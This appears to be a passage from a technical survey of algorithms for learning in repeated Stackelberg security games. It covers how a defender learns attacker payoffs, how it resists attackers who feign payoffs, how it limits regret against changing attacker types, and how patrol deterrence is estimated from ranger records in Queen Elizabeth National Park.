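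Even when these assumptions hold, the algorithm can fail. A binary search may end on the outer edge of the strategy space, where there is no room for a simplex around the point. The algorithm also draws random points without limiting how many digits they have. If such a point lies extremely close to a border, the binary search can need exponentially many queries to separate the two.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues' algorithm needs none of the four assumptions. It queries a point slightly inside a corner rather than the corner itself, where several responses may tie. They prove that if this point is close enough to the corner, the response there shows whether the same action is also optimal at the corner. The algorithm draws its random points from a grid, which limits how many digits they have. A finer grid lowers the probability that an unlucky draw makes the algorithm fail, but it lengthens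 the binary searches and so requires more queries.

### Why security games need fewer queries

In a security game, the defender's actions are placements of guards, and there are far too many of them for an algorithm whose number of queries grows with the number of actions. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, instead search over coverage vectors, which have only one number per target and determine the attacker's response.

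Each query then tests whether a coverage vector belongs to a given target's region. An existing optimisation method can find the best point in an unknown convex region from such tests, but it must start well inside the region. Blum and colleagues find the starting points by working in a slightly shrunken version of the coverage space. The defender optimises as if the attacker would strike only targets whose regions are already known, and gives the rest the minimum coverage. If the attacker strikes a new target, the defender enlarges the space slightly, so that the point just found lies well inside the new region, and starts again. Once the attacker strikes only known targets, the best strategy overall must lie in one of their regions.

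This method still requires each non-empty region to contain a small ball, but the number of queries depends only on the logarithm of the ball's size. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if the attacker would choose the one harmless target only under a single exact coverage vector, the defender would have almost no chance of finding that vector. The calculations between queries can also be slow, since planning is NP-hard in some security games even when the payoffs are known.

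Peng and colleagues need to check only one point per overestimate in a security game. To test whether an undiscovered target could draw the attacker away from target $i$, the defender guards $i$ as heavily as the overestimate allows and leaves every undiscovered target unguarded. If the attacker still attacks $i$, no undiscovered target is more attractive anywhere in the overestimate.

Haghtalab and colleagues avoid mapping the regions. They call a strategy conservative if it puts no coverage on targets that the attacker would not strike anyway. Under mild conditions, exactly one conservative strategy is optimal for the defender, and it also minimizes the attacker's payoff. In the two-target example, this strategy is $c = 2/3$.

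Their algorithm, Clinch, uses this to learn from every attack. Suppose the attacker strikes target 4 when its coverage is 0.3. The defender's best strategy gives the attacker no higher a payoff than this attack does, so it must cover target 4 with probability at least 0.3. Clinch raises the lower bound for that target, queries the strategy at the centre of the remaining possibilities, and repeats. A final series of binary searches removes wasted coverage.

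The table compares how the number of queries grows. $n$ is the number of targets or attacker actions, $m$ the number of defender actions, and $L$ the number of bits of precision. $V$ is the share of strategies in the smallest region that matters, $\zeta$ the allowed probability of failure, $\varepsilon$ the allowed loss in payoff, and $\eta$ the allowed error in coverage. $C$ limits how steeply or gently payoffs can change with coverage.

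| Method | Games | Order of the number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random tries (2009) | any | $\frac{1}{V}\,n\log n + mn^2L$ |
| Corners (2019) | any | $mn^2L + n\binom{m+n}{m}$ |
| Points near corners (2024) | any | $n^2\bigl(m^7L\log\frac{1}{\zeta}+\binom{m+n}{m}\bigr)$, with further logarithmic factors |
| Coverage vectors (2014) | security | $n^{6.5}\bigl(\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon\zeta}+L\bigr)$ |
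| One check per overestimate (2019) | security | $n^3L$ |
| Clinch, exact solution (2022) | security | $n^2L$ |
| Clinch, approximate solution (2022) | security | $n\log\frac{Cn}{\eta}$ |

For 20 targets, $n^{6.5}$ is about 286 million, $n^3$ is 8,000 and $n^2$ is 400. These bounds describe the worst case and leave out constant factors, so they do not predict the number of queries in a particular game. Clinch's approximate version uses close to the fewest queries possible for its level of accuracy, because writing down the answer takes about $n\log(1/\eta)$ bits and observing an attack on one of $n$ targets provides at most $\log n$ bits.

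A perfectly rational attacker is harder to learn about than one who makes mistakes. The rational attacker responds to a repeated commitment the same way every time, so repeating it reveals nothing new. An attacker who follows quantal response attacks each target some of the time, and the frequencies show how the attacker values each target relative to the others. De Nittis and Trovò describe a result that three sufficiently different commitments are enough to learn this attacker's payoffs, provided the defender observes many attacks under each.

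### Weighing information against losses

Minimising the number of queries does not minimise the defender's losses while making them. In the two-target example, the binary search loses 10.2 on average over four rounds. A defender who knew nothing about the attacker could instead play the maximin strategy, $c = 10/11$, which limits the average loss to 0.91 per round whichever target is attacked, or 3.6 over four rounds. After the search, the defender's average loss falls to 0.69 per round, so it takes another 30 rounds to make up for the extra losses during the search.

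A slower search can lose less. The defender could start at $c = 0.85$ and lower the coverage by 0.05 per round until the attacker switches to target 1, at 0.65. This takes five queries but loses only 6.6, because only the last query is on the wrong side of the border. The defender then returns to 0.7 and recovers this loss after ten more rounds. Even one such mistake may be unacceptable if the attack is catastrophic. Blum and colleagues consider learning from attacks questionable when the attackers are terrorists but reasonable when they are smugglers.

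In *Playing Repeated Stackelberg Games with Unknown Opponents*, Marecki, Tesauro and Segal (2012) plan for the total payoff over all rounds. The defender starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the attacker's possible preferences, and updates it after each attack. The value of a commitment therefore depends on both its immediate payoff and what the defender learns from the attacker's response.

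Suppose the defender in the two-target example knows that target 1 is worth either twice or four times as much as target 2, with equal probability. The border is then at 2/3 or 4/5. Coverage of 4/5 is safe in both cases and loses 0.8 per round. Trying 2/3 first loses 0.67 if the guess is right and 3.33 if it is wrong, and either way the defender knows the border afterwards. Over $T$ rounds, the average total loss is

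$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\,T+\tfrac12\left[\tfrac{10}{3}+0.8\,(T-1)\right],$$

which is less than $0.8\,T$ if $T$ is greater than 19. With fewer rounds to go, the defender does better never to find out.

With many possible attackers and commitments, the tree of possible futures is too large to search completely. Marecki and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sample paths through the tree and concentrates on the commitments that have done best so far. Blum and colleagues note that the method converges to the defender's optimal strategy, but with no known bound on how long this takes.

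The attacker in this model is unknown but does not change. If different attackers arrive in different rounds, the defender may learn little about the next attacker from the response of the last. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* handles such sequences, but it assumes the defender already knows each attacker type's payoffs.

### Attackers who feign other payoffs

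An attacker who returns many times has a reason to mislead the defender about its payoffs. Letchford and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the attacker considers only the current round, or that a new attacker with the same payoffs arrives each time. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) show what can happen without either assumption in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*.

In their example, one guard protects targets A and B, which are worth 3 and 1 to the attacker. A successful attack on either costs the defender 1. The defender's best commitment is to guard A three quarters of the time. The attacker then attacks A, and the average payoffs are 3/4 for the attacker and −1/4 for the defender.

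Now suppose the attacker responds to every query as if both targets were worth 1. The defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker again strikes A, which is consistent with the feigned payoffs, and gets 3/2, while the defender gets −1/2. The defender cannot detect the deception by observing more attacks, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally would behave the same way.

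The feigned payoffs are the exact opposite of the defender's. Gan and colleagues prove that in any security game of this kind, the attacker can do no better than to lead the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy guards every target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, every optimal deception leads to it, and feigning the exact opposite of the defender's payoffs is one such deception. The defender could have computed the maximin strategy without making any queries.

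In the earlier game with losses of 10 and 1, the attacker would act as if target 1 were worth ten times as much as target 2. The defender would then set $c = 10/11$, and the attacker would strike target 2 for an average payoff of 0.91 instead of 0.67. Exaggerating further would backfire, because the defender would guard target 1 so heavily that it would rather be attacked there, and the attacker would have to strike target 1 to remain convincing.

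The theorem covers only payoffs after the learning is over, so it leaves out what the attacker gives up while misleading the defender. It also assumes that the attacker keeps up the deception forever. The attacker must also find out which deception works best. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) shows that an attacker who doesn't know the defender's payoffs can learn this from a polynomial number of the defender's optimal commitments.

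### Committing to a rule for using what is learned

The deception works because the defender always plays the optimal strategy for the payoffs it has learned. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a different rule for turning those payoffs into coverage. The attacker knows the rule and chooses which payoffs to feign, if any.

Their first example subtracts 0.01 from the coverage of B, whatever the defender learns. An attacker who pretends to value the targets equally must then attack B to stay consistent, and gets only 0.51. That is less than the 0.75 from responding honestly under the original rule, so the attacker no longer benefits from this deception. But if the attacker responds honestly, the same subtraction makes it switch from A to B, and the defender's payoff falls from −0.25 to −0.76, which is worse than being deceived.

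A better rule is to make the deduction only if the attacker appears to value the targets equally. Suppose there are only two possible attackers, the one with values 3 and 1 and another that values the targets equally. Then neither gains by imitating the other, and the defender gets −0.25 against the first and −0.51 against the second, almost as much as if it had known their payoffs from the start.

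To compare rules, Gan and colleagues shift all payoffs so that none is negative. For each type of attacker, they divide the defender's payoff under a rule by what the defender would have earned under the usual rule if the attacker had responded honestly. The lowest of these ratios is the rule's efficiency. Adding 1 to the payoffs in the example gives the usual rule an efficiency of 0.5/0.75, or 67%, and the better rule 0.49/0.5, or 98%. These percentages depend on the size of the shift, so they can be compared only on the same scale. Comparing the rules' worst-case payoffs directly would be useless, because no rule can earn the defender more than the maximin payoff against an attacker whose payoffs really are the exact opposite of the defender's.

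If there are finitely many attacker types, an efficient algorithm finds the best rule. It sets a target efficiency and considers the types in order, starting with the one against which the defender can earn the most. For each type, it looks for coverage that meets the target without tempting any earlier type to imitate this one. Binary search then finds the highest target that can be met for every type. Every type does best by responding honestly to this rule. The same problem is NP-hard for general games with commitment.

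Gan and colleagues also propose a heuristic for when the list is infinite or unknown. The defender keeps the usual coverage but randomly chooses which of the tied targets to nudge the attacker towards, giving higher probability to targets where an attack does less harm. This makes deception less rewarding but does not always prevent it. With targets A and B, an attacker who pretended to value both equally would be nudged towards each half the time and would get an average payoff of 1, compared with 3/4 for being honest.

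In simulations with 100 random types, ignoring manipulation hurt the defender very little. But when the researchers added one type whose payoffs were the exact opposite of the defender's, other types could imitate it, and the usual rule did much worse than the best one. The heuristic generally fell in between. The danger therefore depends largely on whether the defender can rule out such an opponent, which is difficult in security because such opponents are plausible.

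### Attackers who weigh the future

Deception costs the attacker something now in return for a gain later. Haghtalab and colleagues exploit this by making the defender slow to react. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker's discount factor per round is $\gamma$. If the defender waits $D$ rounds before acting on an attack, a false response can affect only later payoffs, which are worth at most

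$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

to the attacker today. The attacker will therefore never give up more than this amount to mislead the defender. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of 66 rounds brings it below 0.01.

The remaining errors matter near the borders, where the attacker loses little by striking the wrong target. With values of 2 and 1, an attacker willing to give up 0.03 in payoff may strike either target whenever $c$ is between 0.657 and 0.677. Clinch therefore raises each lower bound slightly less than the response would justify. The defender also keeps its final coverage a short distance from the border, on the safe side.

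The defender does not have to waste the waiting time. A version called BatchedClinch makes one query, plays the best strategy found so far for a fixed number of rounds, and then makes the next query. Its regret over $T$ rounds, measured against the best commitment to an honest attacker, grows roughly in proportion to

$$n\left(\log T+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

apart from further logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round approaches zero. If the defender does not know $\gamma$, it can run several copies of Clinch with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, at the price of somewhat higher regret.

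Patient attackers make this approach slow. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the delay needed to bring the possible sacrifice below 0.01 rises from 66 rounds to 917. A defender who made one commitment a day would have to wait two and a half years between queries. No delay is long enough against an attacker who does not discount, as in Gan and colleagues' model.

The discount factor can also represent the chance that the attacker will still be active in the next round. A smuggler with a one in ten chance of arrest on each trip has $\gamma = 0.9$ even without impatience. Such a smuggler has much less to gain from misleading the defender than an organisation that expects to operate for years.

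## Learning against a changing sequence of attackers

A defender who faces many different attackers must keep learning even after working out one set of payoffs. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who knows the payoffs of $k$ types of attacker but not which type will come next. In each round, the defender commits to a coverage vector $c_t$, and an attacker of type $a_t$ observes it and attacks its best target. An adversary chooses the sequence of types before play begins and may choose it to hurt the defender.

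No learner can promise a high payoff against every sequence, so researchers measure performance by regret. If $U_d(c,a)$ is the defender's payoff when type $a$ responds to coverage $c$, the regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\max_{c}\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_d(c,a_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_d(c_t,a_t),$$

averaged over the defender's own random choices. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round, $R_T/T$, approaches zero. For example, a regret of $\sqrt T$ is 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. In the long run, the defender does as well as if it had known from the start how often each type would come and had picked the best fixed strategy.

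Suppose one guard protects a bank and a shop, and the defender loses 1 whenever a thief attacks the unguarded one. Bank thieves value the bank at 2 and the shop at 1, and shop thieves value them the other way round. If 70 of 100 attackers are bank thieves, the best fixed strategy guards the bank two thirds of the time and loses 43.3 in total. A defender who splits the guard's time evenly loses 50, so its regret is the difference, 6.7.

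The comparison lets each attacker respond to the alternative strategy. Otherwise, the record of attacks would be misleading. For example, if the guard is at the bank 90% of the time, both types of attacker strike the shop. A defender who treated those attacks as fixed would move the guard to the shop permanently, and both types would then switch to the bank.

How fast the defender learns depends on what it sees after each attack. With full feedback, it learns the attacker's type and can work out how that attacker would have responded to any other strategy. With partial feedback, it sees only which target was attacked. This can be just as informative. For example, if the defender covers a bank and a shop equally, only bank thieves attack the bank, so an attack there identifies the type. But if the defender covers the bank 90% of the time, both types attack the shop, and the attack gives no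 information about the type.

### Corner strategies

Standard learning methods choose from a finite list of options, but there are infinitely many coverage vectors. Balcan, Blum and colleagues reduce them to a finite list by intersecting the best-response regions of all the attacker types. Within each intersection, each type's target stays the same, so the defender's total payoff against any sequence of attackers is linear in the coverage. A linear function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner, so the best fixed strategy for any sequence is at one of the corners.

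In the example, shop thieves switch targets when coverage of the bank is 1/3, and bank thieves switch when it is 2/3. This gives four corner strategies.

| Coverage of the bank | Loss to a bank thief | Loss to a shop thief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table breaks ties in the defender's favour, which the defender can nearly enforce by choosing a point just inside the region.

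Choosing from such a list is the problem of learning with expert advice, in which each corner strategy plays the part of an expert. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018), in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, describe one solution, the polynomial weights algorithm. Every strategy $j$ starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the defender draws a strategy with probability proportional to its weight. After seeing the attacker's type, the defender works out the loss $\ell_t(j)$ that each strategy would have suffered and updates

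$$w(j)\leftarrow w(j)\,\bigl(1-\varepsilon\,\ell_t(j)\bigr).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, after 70 bank thieves and 30 shop thieves, the defender chooses to cover the bank two thirds of the time with probability 80%, and one third of the time with probability just under 20%. The probabilities of the two strategies that never move the guard are now close to zero.

If losses lie between 0 and 1 and there are $N$ strategies, the algorithm's total loss is at most

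$$(1+\varepsilon)\,L_{\min}+\frac{\ln N}{\varepsilon},$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the loss of the best strategy in hindsight. Setting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$ gives a regret of at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. The logarithm is essential because there can be a huge number of corners. With ten targets and five types, Balcan, Blum and colleagues' bound allows about $10^{37}$, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 85. Their regret bound for $n$ targets and full feedback is of order

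$$\sqrt{T\,n^2k\log(nk)}.$$

The defender must commit to the strategy it draws, not to the average of the strategies on the list. Suppose the defender tosses a coin each round to choose between guarding only the bank and guarding only the shop. Each target is guarded half the time on average, but an attacker who sees the result of the toss always strikes the unguarded one. If the defender instead committed to guarding each target with probability 1/2, it would stop half the attacks.

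Attackers need time to observe each new commitment. Balcan, Blum and colleagues suggest Follow the Lazy Leader, a learning method that keeps the same strategy for roughly $\sqrt T$ rounds on average.

### Why partial feedback costs more

A defender who sees only which target was attacked cannot calculate how much each other strategy would have lost. There are far too many corner strategies to try each in turn, so Balcan, Blum and colleagues estimate how often each attacker type appears. These frequencies determine the average loss of every strategy.

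The defender divides the $T$ rounds into $Z$ blocks. It plays a few test strategies at random times in each block and follows the current weights in the remaining rounds. In the bank example, one test at even coverage is enough. The test detects a bank thief with probability equal to the share of bank thieves in that block, so its result is an unbiased estimate of that share. With more types, there may be no strategy that draws a different response from each type, but $k$ well-chosen tests always provide the necessary estimates. Each test requires the defender to monitor only one target, which suits rangers who cannot search a whole park for snares.

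The tests are costly because a test strategy may perform badly, and the defender has to repeat them in every block. Apart from factors that depend on the size of the game, the regret is about

$$Z+\frac{T}{\sqrt Z}.$$

The first term is the regret due to testing. The second arises because the defender updates its weights only $Z$ times, and each update affects $T/Z$ rounds. The two terms balance at $Z=T^{2/3}$, so the regret is also of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, this gives 10,000 blocks of 100 rounds each.

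The full bound is of order $T^{2/3}\,nk\log^{1/3}(nk)$, and it guarantees little in a short game. With ten targets, five types and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 36,600 even without its constant factor. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so no defender's regret over those rounds could exceed 20,000.

Both bounds require a limited set of attacker types. Balcan, Blum and colleagues prove this with a game in which one of three targets is harmless. The defender divides its guard between the other two, and each attacker strikes the harmless target only if the split falls within a certain interval. A coin toss decides whether the next attacker's interval is the left or right half of the previous one, so the defender guesses wrong half the time and loses $T/2$ on average. A single split inside the last interval would have led every attacker to the harmless target, with no loss. The construction uses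 almost $2^{T+1}$ types, and the result holds even with full feedback.

### One payoff that informs every strategy

Later methods describe each strategy by its payoffs, so they don't need separate test blocks. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies how an informed party can influence others by choosing what to reveal, but its method also applies to Stackelberg games. The method represents a strategy as a vector with one payoff for each type, such as a row of the table above. The payoff in any round is the entry for the type that arrives, so it is linear in the vector even though it jumps as the coverage changes. Existing algorithms for linear problems can therefore learn from the payoff alone, and the regret falls to order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

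Real defenders may also know something about the coming round, such as the weather or how crowded a terminal is. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Harris, Wu and Balcan, 2024) adds this information to the model. The defender now competes with the best fixed rule for choosing coverage based on the information. If an adversary chooses both the information and the attackers, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$. If one of the two is random, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ with full feedback and $T^{2/3}$ with partial feedback.

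*Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the second figure to $\sqrt T\log T$. In each round, its algorithm lists the payoff vectors available under the current conditions, picks one and plays the strategy that produces it. If the types come from a fixed but unknown distribution, the algorithm picks the vector with the highest payoff under the most favourable distribution that still fits the evidence, which leads it to try strategies that might turn out well.

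The method also works if the defender does not know its own payoffs, provided they depend linearly on the side information. This makes the learning problem larger. With four attacker types, four actions for each player and two numbers describing the conditions, the vectors grow from 4 entries to 128. The defender must still know every attacker type's payoffs.

Most of these methods assume a single attacker per round, although Bernasconi and colleagues also cover several opponents at once if the learner knows in advance which combinations of types can appear. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows up to $C$ attackers at once, each striking up to $F$ targets. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each strikes can change from round to round. The defender sees only the total number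 of attacks on each target, which may not reveal who was responsible.

The defender doesn't need to know, because the payoffs of a few basis strategies determine those of all the others. In the table above, the losses in the rows for 0 and 1 are the sums of the losses in the rows for 1/3 and 2/3. This holds however many thieves of each type arrive.

Suppose two bank thieves and one shop thief come in the same round. The loss would be 5/3 at coverage 1/3, 4/3 at coverage 2/3, and 3 at either extreme. The defender tosses a coin to choose between 1/3 and 2/3, then doubles the observed loss because each strategy is tried only half the time. The defender records zero for the strategy not tried.

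| Strategy played | Estimated loss at 1/3 | Estimated loss at 2/3 | Estimated loss at 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10/3 | 0 | 10/3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| Average | 5/3 | 4/3 | 3 |

Each estimate is crude, but the averages are exactly right, including those for strategies the defender never plays.

In the general method, $b(s)$ lists the amounts of each basis strategy that make up strategy $s$. If the defender plays $s$ with probability $p(s)$ and observes a loss of $\ell$ after playing $s_t$, it estimates the losses of the basis strategies as

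$$\hat g=S^{-1}\,b(s_t)\,\ell,\qquad S=\sum_s p(s)\,b(s)\,b(s)^{\top}.$$

The estimate for any strategy $s$ is then $b(s)\cdot\hat g$. The matrix $S^{-1}$ generalises the doubling in the example. Chen, Zhang and colleagues choose the basis so that every entry of $b(s)$ lies between −1 and 1, which limits how much the errors in the basis estimates can grow. With $K$ types, the basis needs at most $KF$ strategies.

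Every round now improves the estimates, including rounds in which the defender plays the strategy it currently prefers. The defender still sometimes plays a random basis strategy, but the number of such rounds and the regret both grow only as $\sqrt T$. The table leaves out constants and factors that depend on the size of the game.

| Method | Feedback | Growth of regret | Value at $T=10{,}000$ |
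|---|---|---|---|
| Corner strategies (2015) | attacker's type | $\sqrt T$ | 100 |
| Test strategies in blocks (2015) | target | $T^{2/3}$ | 464 |
| Payoff vectors (2023) | target | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ | 303 |
| Side information (2024) | target | $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$ | 973 |
| Side information with payoff vectors (2025) | target | $\sqrt T\log T$ | 921 |
| Basis strategies (2026) | attacks per target | $\sqrt T$ | 100 |

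The logarithms matter over realistic periods because the 2025 method improves on the 2024 one only after about 5,500 rounds, or 15 years at one round a day.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat $\sqrt T$ growth in their model, even with full feedback. Their proof uses the game in which unpredictable coin tosses set the attack intensity. By chance, one side usually comes up more often, by a margin of order $\sqrt T$, and the best strategy in hindsight benefits from this. The upper and lower bounds match only in how they grow with $T$. With one attacker and 10,000 rounds of this game, the lower bound is 14 and the best upper bound is almost 1,200.

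### Computing the next commitment

A method with low regret can still be slow to compute. Both the 2015 methods and the 2026 method for partial feedback keep a weight for every corner strategy. With one guard, ten targets and five attacker types, Chen, Zhang and colleagues' bound allows up to about five quadrillion corner strategies.

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, prove a general result that links the difficulty of learning to that of planning. If it is hard even to approximate the best strategy against a known distribution of opponents, then no polynomial-time learner can make its average regret vanish, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

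A defender with a good planning program does not need the list of corners. The simplest approach is to count how often each type has appeared and play the best commitment against those counts. But this makes the defender predictable, and an adversary can exploit that. In the bank example, the adversary sends a bank thief when the defender is about to play 1/3 and a shop thief when it is about to play 2/3. The defender loses 2/3 every round, although playing either strategy throughout would have lost only 1/2 on average.

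Follow the Perturbed Leader fixes this by adding random noise to the counts before planning. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) combines it with DOBSS, the solver behind the Los Angeles airport system. DOBSS cannot handle attackers who strike varying numbers of targets, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues use a new mixed-integer program. The program's size grows in proportion to $KFn$, but solving it can still take exponential time in the worst case. With full feedback, the regret is at most $4CF\sqrt{K(F+1)T}$.

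### Learning without knowing any payoffs

A defender may not be able to list the attacker types. In *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge*, Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2016) assume the defender has no prior knowledge of either player's payoffs or of how the attacker behaves. The defender has $k$ guards and $n$ targets, and the attacker can strike up to $m$ targets per round. The attacker may know every past patrol but cannot see where the guards are in the current round. The defender learns only what happens at the targets it guards.

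If a target is attacked, the reward for guarding it is the defender's payoff with a guard there minus the payoff without one; otherwise the reward is zero. The algorithm, FPL-UE, keeps a running estimate of the total reward at each target. It usually adds random noise to these estimates and picks the patrol with the highest estimated reward. Occasionally, it instead picks from a set of exploration patrols that together cover every target.

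Since the defender sees a reward only when a guard is present, it divides each observed reward by the probability of guarding that target. A reward of 0.4 at a target it guards a fifth of the time counts as 2. The probability of guarding a target has no simple formula, so the algorithm simulates its own choice repeatedly until the target comes up. The number of attempts averages one divided by the probability, so the algorithm multiplies the reward by that number instead. It stops after a fixed number of attempts even if the target has not come up, which introduces a small error.

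The regret is of order

$$\sqrt{k\,m\,T\,\min(m,k)\,\log n}.$$

Xu and colleagues also compare FPL-UE with an ideal defender who sees each attack in advance. Without scheduling constraints, FPL-UE earns at least $k/n$ of that defender's reward, minus a term of order $\sqrt T$. This guarantee is weak, because guards who choose targets uniformly at random also earn $k/n$ of that reward. With $k = 10$ guards and $n = 100$ targets, $k/n$ is only 10%.

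The simulations used 100 targets, 10 guards and 1,000 rounds, with 1, 5 or 15 attacks per round. Xu and colleagues tested five attackers:

- one who chose targets at random
- one who tried only to hurt the defender
- one who always struck the same targets
- one who responded optimally to the defender's average past coverage
- one who responded to that average by quantal response.

FPL-UE's average regret fell over time against all five attackers. An earlier version without the exploration patrols did not converge against the third and fourth. These two were also the hardest for FPL-UE. With 15 attacks per round, its regret against them was still about 1.2 per round, out of a possible 15.

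Xu and colleagues also tested a defender who knew the attacker's payoffs and fitted the SUQR model to past attacks. This defender did slightly better than FPL-UE against the random and quantal-response attackers, and showed no clear advantage against the other three. Each plot shows a single randomly generated game because averaging over games would have obscured the trend. Small differences between the methods therefore mean little. Klíma and colleagues had already tried several standard learning algorithms on repeated border patrols, but Xu and colleagues note that this work was purely experimental and had no performance guarantees.

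Regret also has a different meaning when payoffs are unknown. Balcan, Blum and colleagues can calculate how each attacker would have responded to a different commitment. Xu and colleagues can't calculate these responses, so they compare the defender with the best fixed patrol against the attacks that actually happened. This is a poor standard if patrols affect later attacks.

Suppose a poacher always sets a snare in whichever of two areas the ranger did not visit the day before. A ranger who tosses a coin every day to choose an area finds about half the snares. The snares are split about evenly between the areas, so staying in either one would also have found about half of those same snares, and the ranger's average regret is close to zero. But the poacher would have placed the snares differently if the ranger had followed another policy. A ranger who stayed in one area would have found almost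 none, and one who alternated would have found almost all of them.

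## Attackers who react to past patrols, and planning with an uncertain model of them

If a poacher always avoids the area that the ranger visited yesterday, a ranger who alternates between two areas can find almost every snare. The poacher's reaction can be modeled as part of an MDP in which the state is the area the ranger visited yesterday, the action is the area the ranger visits today, and the reward is 1 if the two differ. Real poachers, illegal loggers and illegal fishers also react to past patrols, but the defender has to use incomplete records to estimate how strongly they react, and then plan with a transition function that may be wrong.

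### Deterrence as a transition function

Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, divide a park into cells of one square kilometre. In each period $t$, rangers put effort $a_i^{(t)}$, between 0 and 1, into cell $i$, and their total effort cannot exceed a budget. A poacher sets a snare in the cell with probability

$$p_i^{(t)}=\operatorname{logistic}\Bigl(z_i+\beta\,a_i^{(t-1)}+\eta\!\!\sum_{j\text{ near }i}\!\! a_j^{(t-1)}\Bigr),\qquad \operatorname{logistic}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

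Here $z_i$ is the cell's attractiveness to poachers. The negative coefficient $\beta$ represents deterrence, and the positive coefficient $\eta$ represents displacement from neighbouring cells. For example, with $z_i=0$, $\beta=-2$ and $\eta=0.5$, the chance of a snare is 50% if there were no patrols nearby. After a full-effort patrol, it falls to 12% in the patrolled cell and rises to 62% in a neighbouring cell.

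Wildlife then grows, and snares reduce it unless rangers remove them in time:

$$w_i^{(t)}=\max\bigl\{0,\;(w_i^{(t-1)})^{\psi}-\alpha\,k_i^{(t)}\,(1-a_i^{(t)})\bigr\},$$

where $k_i^{(t)}$ is 1 if there is a snare and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the damage a snare does, and $\psi>1$ sets the growth rate. The state consists of the last period's patrol effort, the last period's wildlife and the time. The only reward is the total wildlife at the end. (The published formula uses the previous period's snares, in which case the state would have to include them too.) The growth term works only for densities above 1. With $\psi=1.1$, a density of 10 grows to 12.6, but a density of 0.5 shrinks to 0.47 even without poaching.

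This attacker responds to past patrols, not to the defender's policy, so a defender who knows the coefficients does not need to randomise. A poacher who learned the schedule could exploit it, but the model omits this possibility.

### Estimating the response from ranger records

Xu and colleagues fit the curve to records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. They used 138,000 GPS positions from seven years of patrols to work out how far rangers walked in each cell each month. The rangers mostly found snares, but they also found cartridges and traditional weapons and encountered poachers.

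Rangers see only the attacks they come across, so the fitted curve gives the probability of finding illegal activity. It includes an extra term, $\gamma\,a_i^{(t)}$, for current effort, because rangers who search longer find more. The last column of the table converts the coefficient on past effort into the change in the odds of a find per unit of effort, as normalised in the paper.

| Period of past patrols | Period of finds | Current effort ($\gamma$) | Past effort ($\beta$) | Change in odds |
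|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.074 | −0.165 | −15% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0.685 | −0.077 | −7% |
| 1 year | 1 month | 1.061 | −0.217 | −20% |
| 1 year | 3 months | 0.676 | −0.042 | −4% |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2.159 | −0.306 | −26% |

All these coefficients are statistically significant at the 5% level. Xu and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence from real poaching data that patrols deter poachers, after earlier studies had been inconclusive.

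The negative coefficients could also arise because rangers remove the snares they find, so a heavily patrolled cell may contain fewer snares the next month even if poachers behave as before. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that rangers remove only about 10% of snares, which would limit this effect, but most of the estimated deterrence effects are small too.

The evidence for displacement is harder to interpret. When Xu and colleagues added past patrols in neighbouring cells to their model, the coefficient was between 0.39 and 0.70, depending on the size of the neighbourhood, while the coefficient on past patrols in the cell itself was about −0.1. Taken literally, the highest figure means that one more unit of effort in a cell lowers the odds of a find there by 9% and doubles them in each adjacent cell. Poachers may well move to adjacent cells, but rangers may also concentrate on a district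 when they hear of poaching there, in which case patrols and finds would rise together without either causing the other.

This is part of a wider problem with ranger records. Suppose two cells contain 20 snares each, and each hour of searching finds one. Rangers who spend nine hours in the first cell and one hour in the second will record nine snares and one snare, respectively. Including current effort in the curve corrects for this difference, but it can't correct for a cell that nobody visits. A planner who treats few or no recorded snares as a sign of safety will keep sending rangers to the first cell, and the next year's data will be even more lopsided.

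Setting the current-effort term to zero still gives the chance that rangers find a snare at average effort, which could be far below the chance that a snare is there. Randomly varying patrols would help separate deterrence from the rangers' own choices, and independent snare counts would show how many snares they miss.

### Fitting for accuracy or for a good plan

The defender usually first fits a model of the attacker's behaviour as accurately as possible and then plans against it. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019) argue in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* that this can waste limited data, because some errors in the model matter much more to the plan than others.

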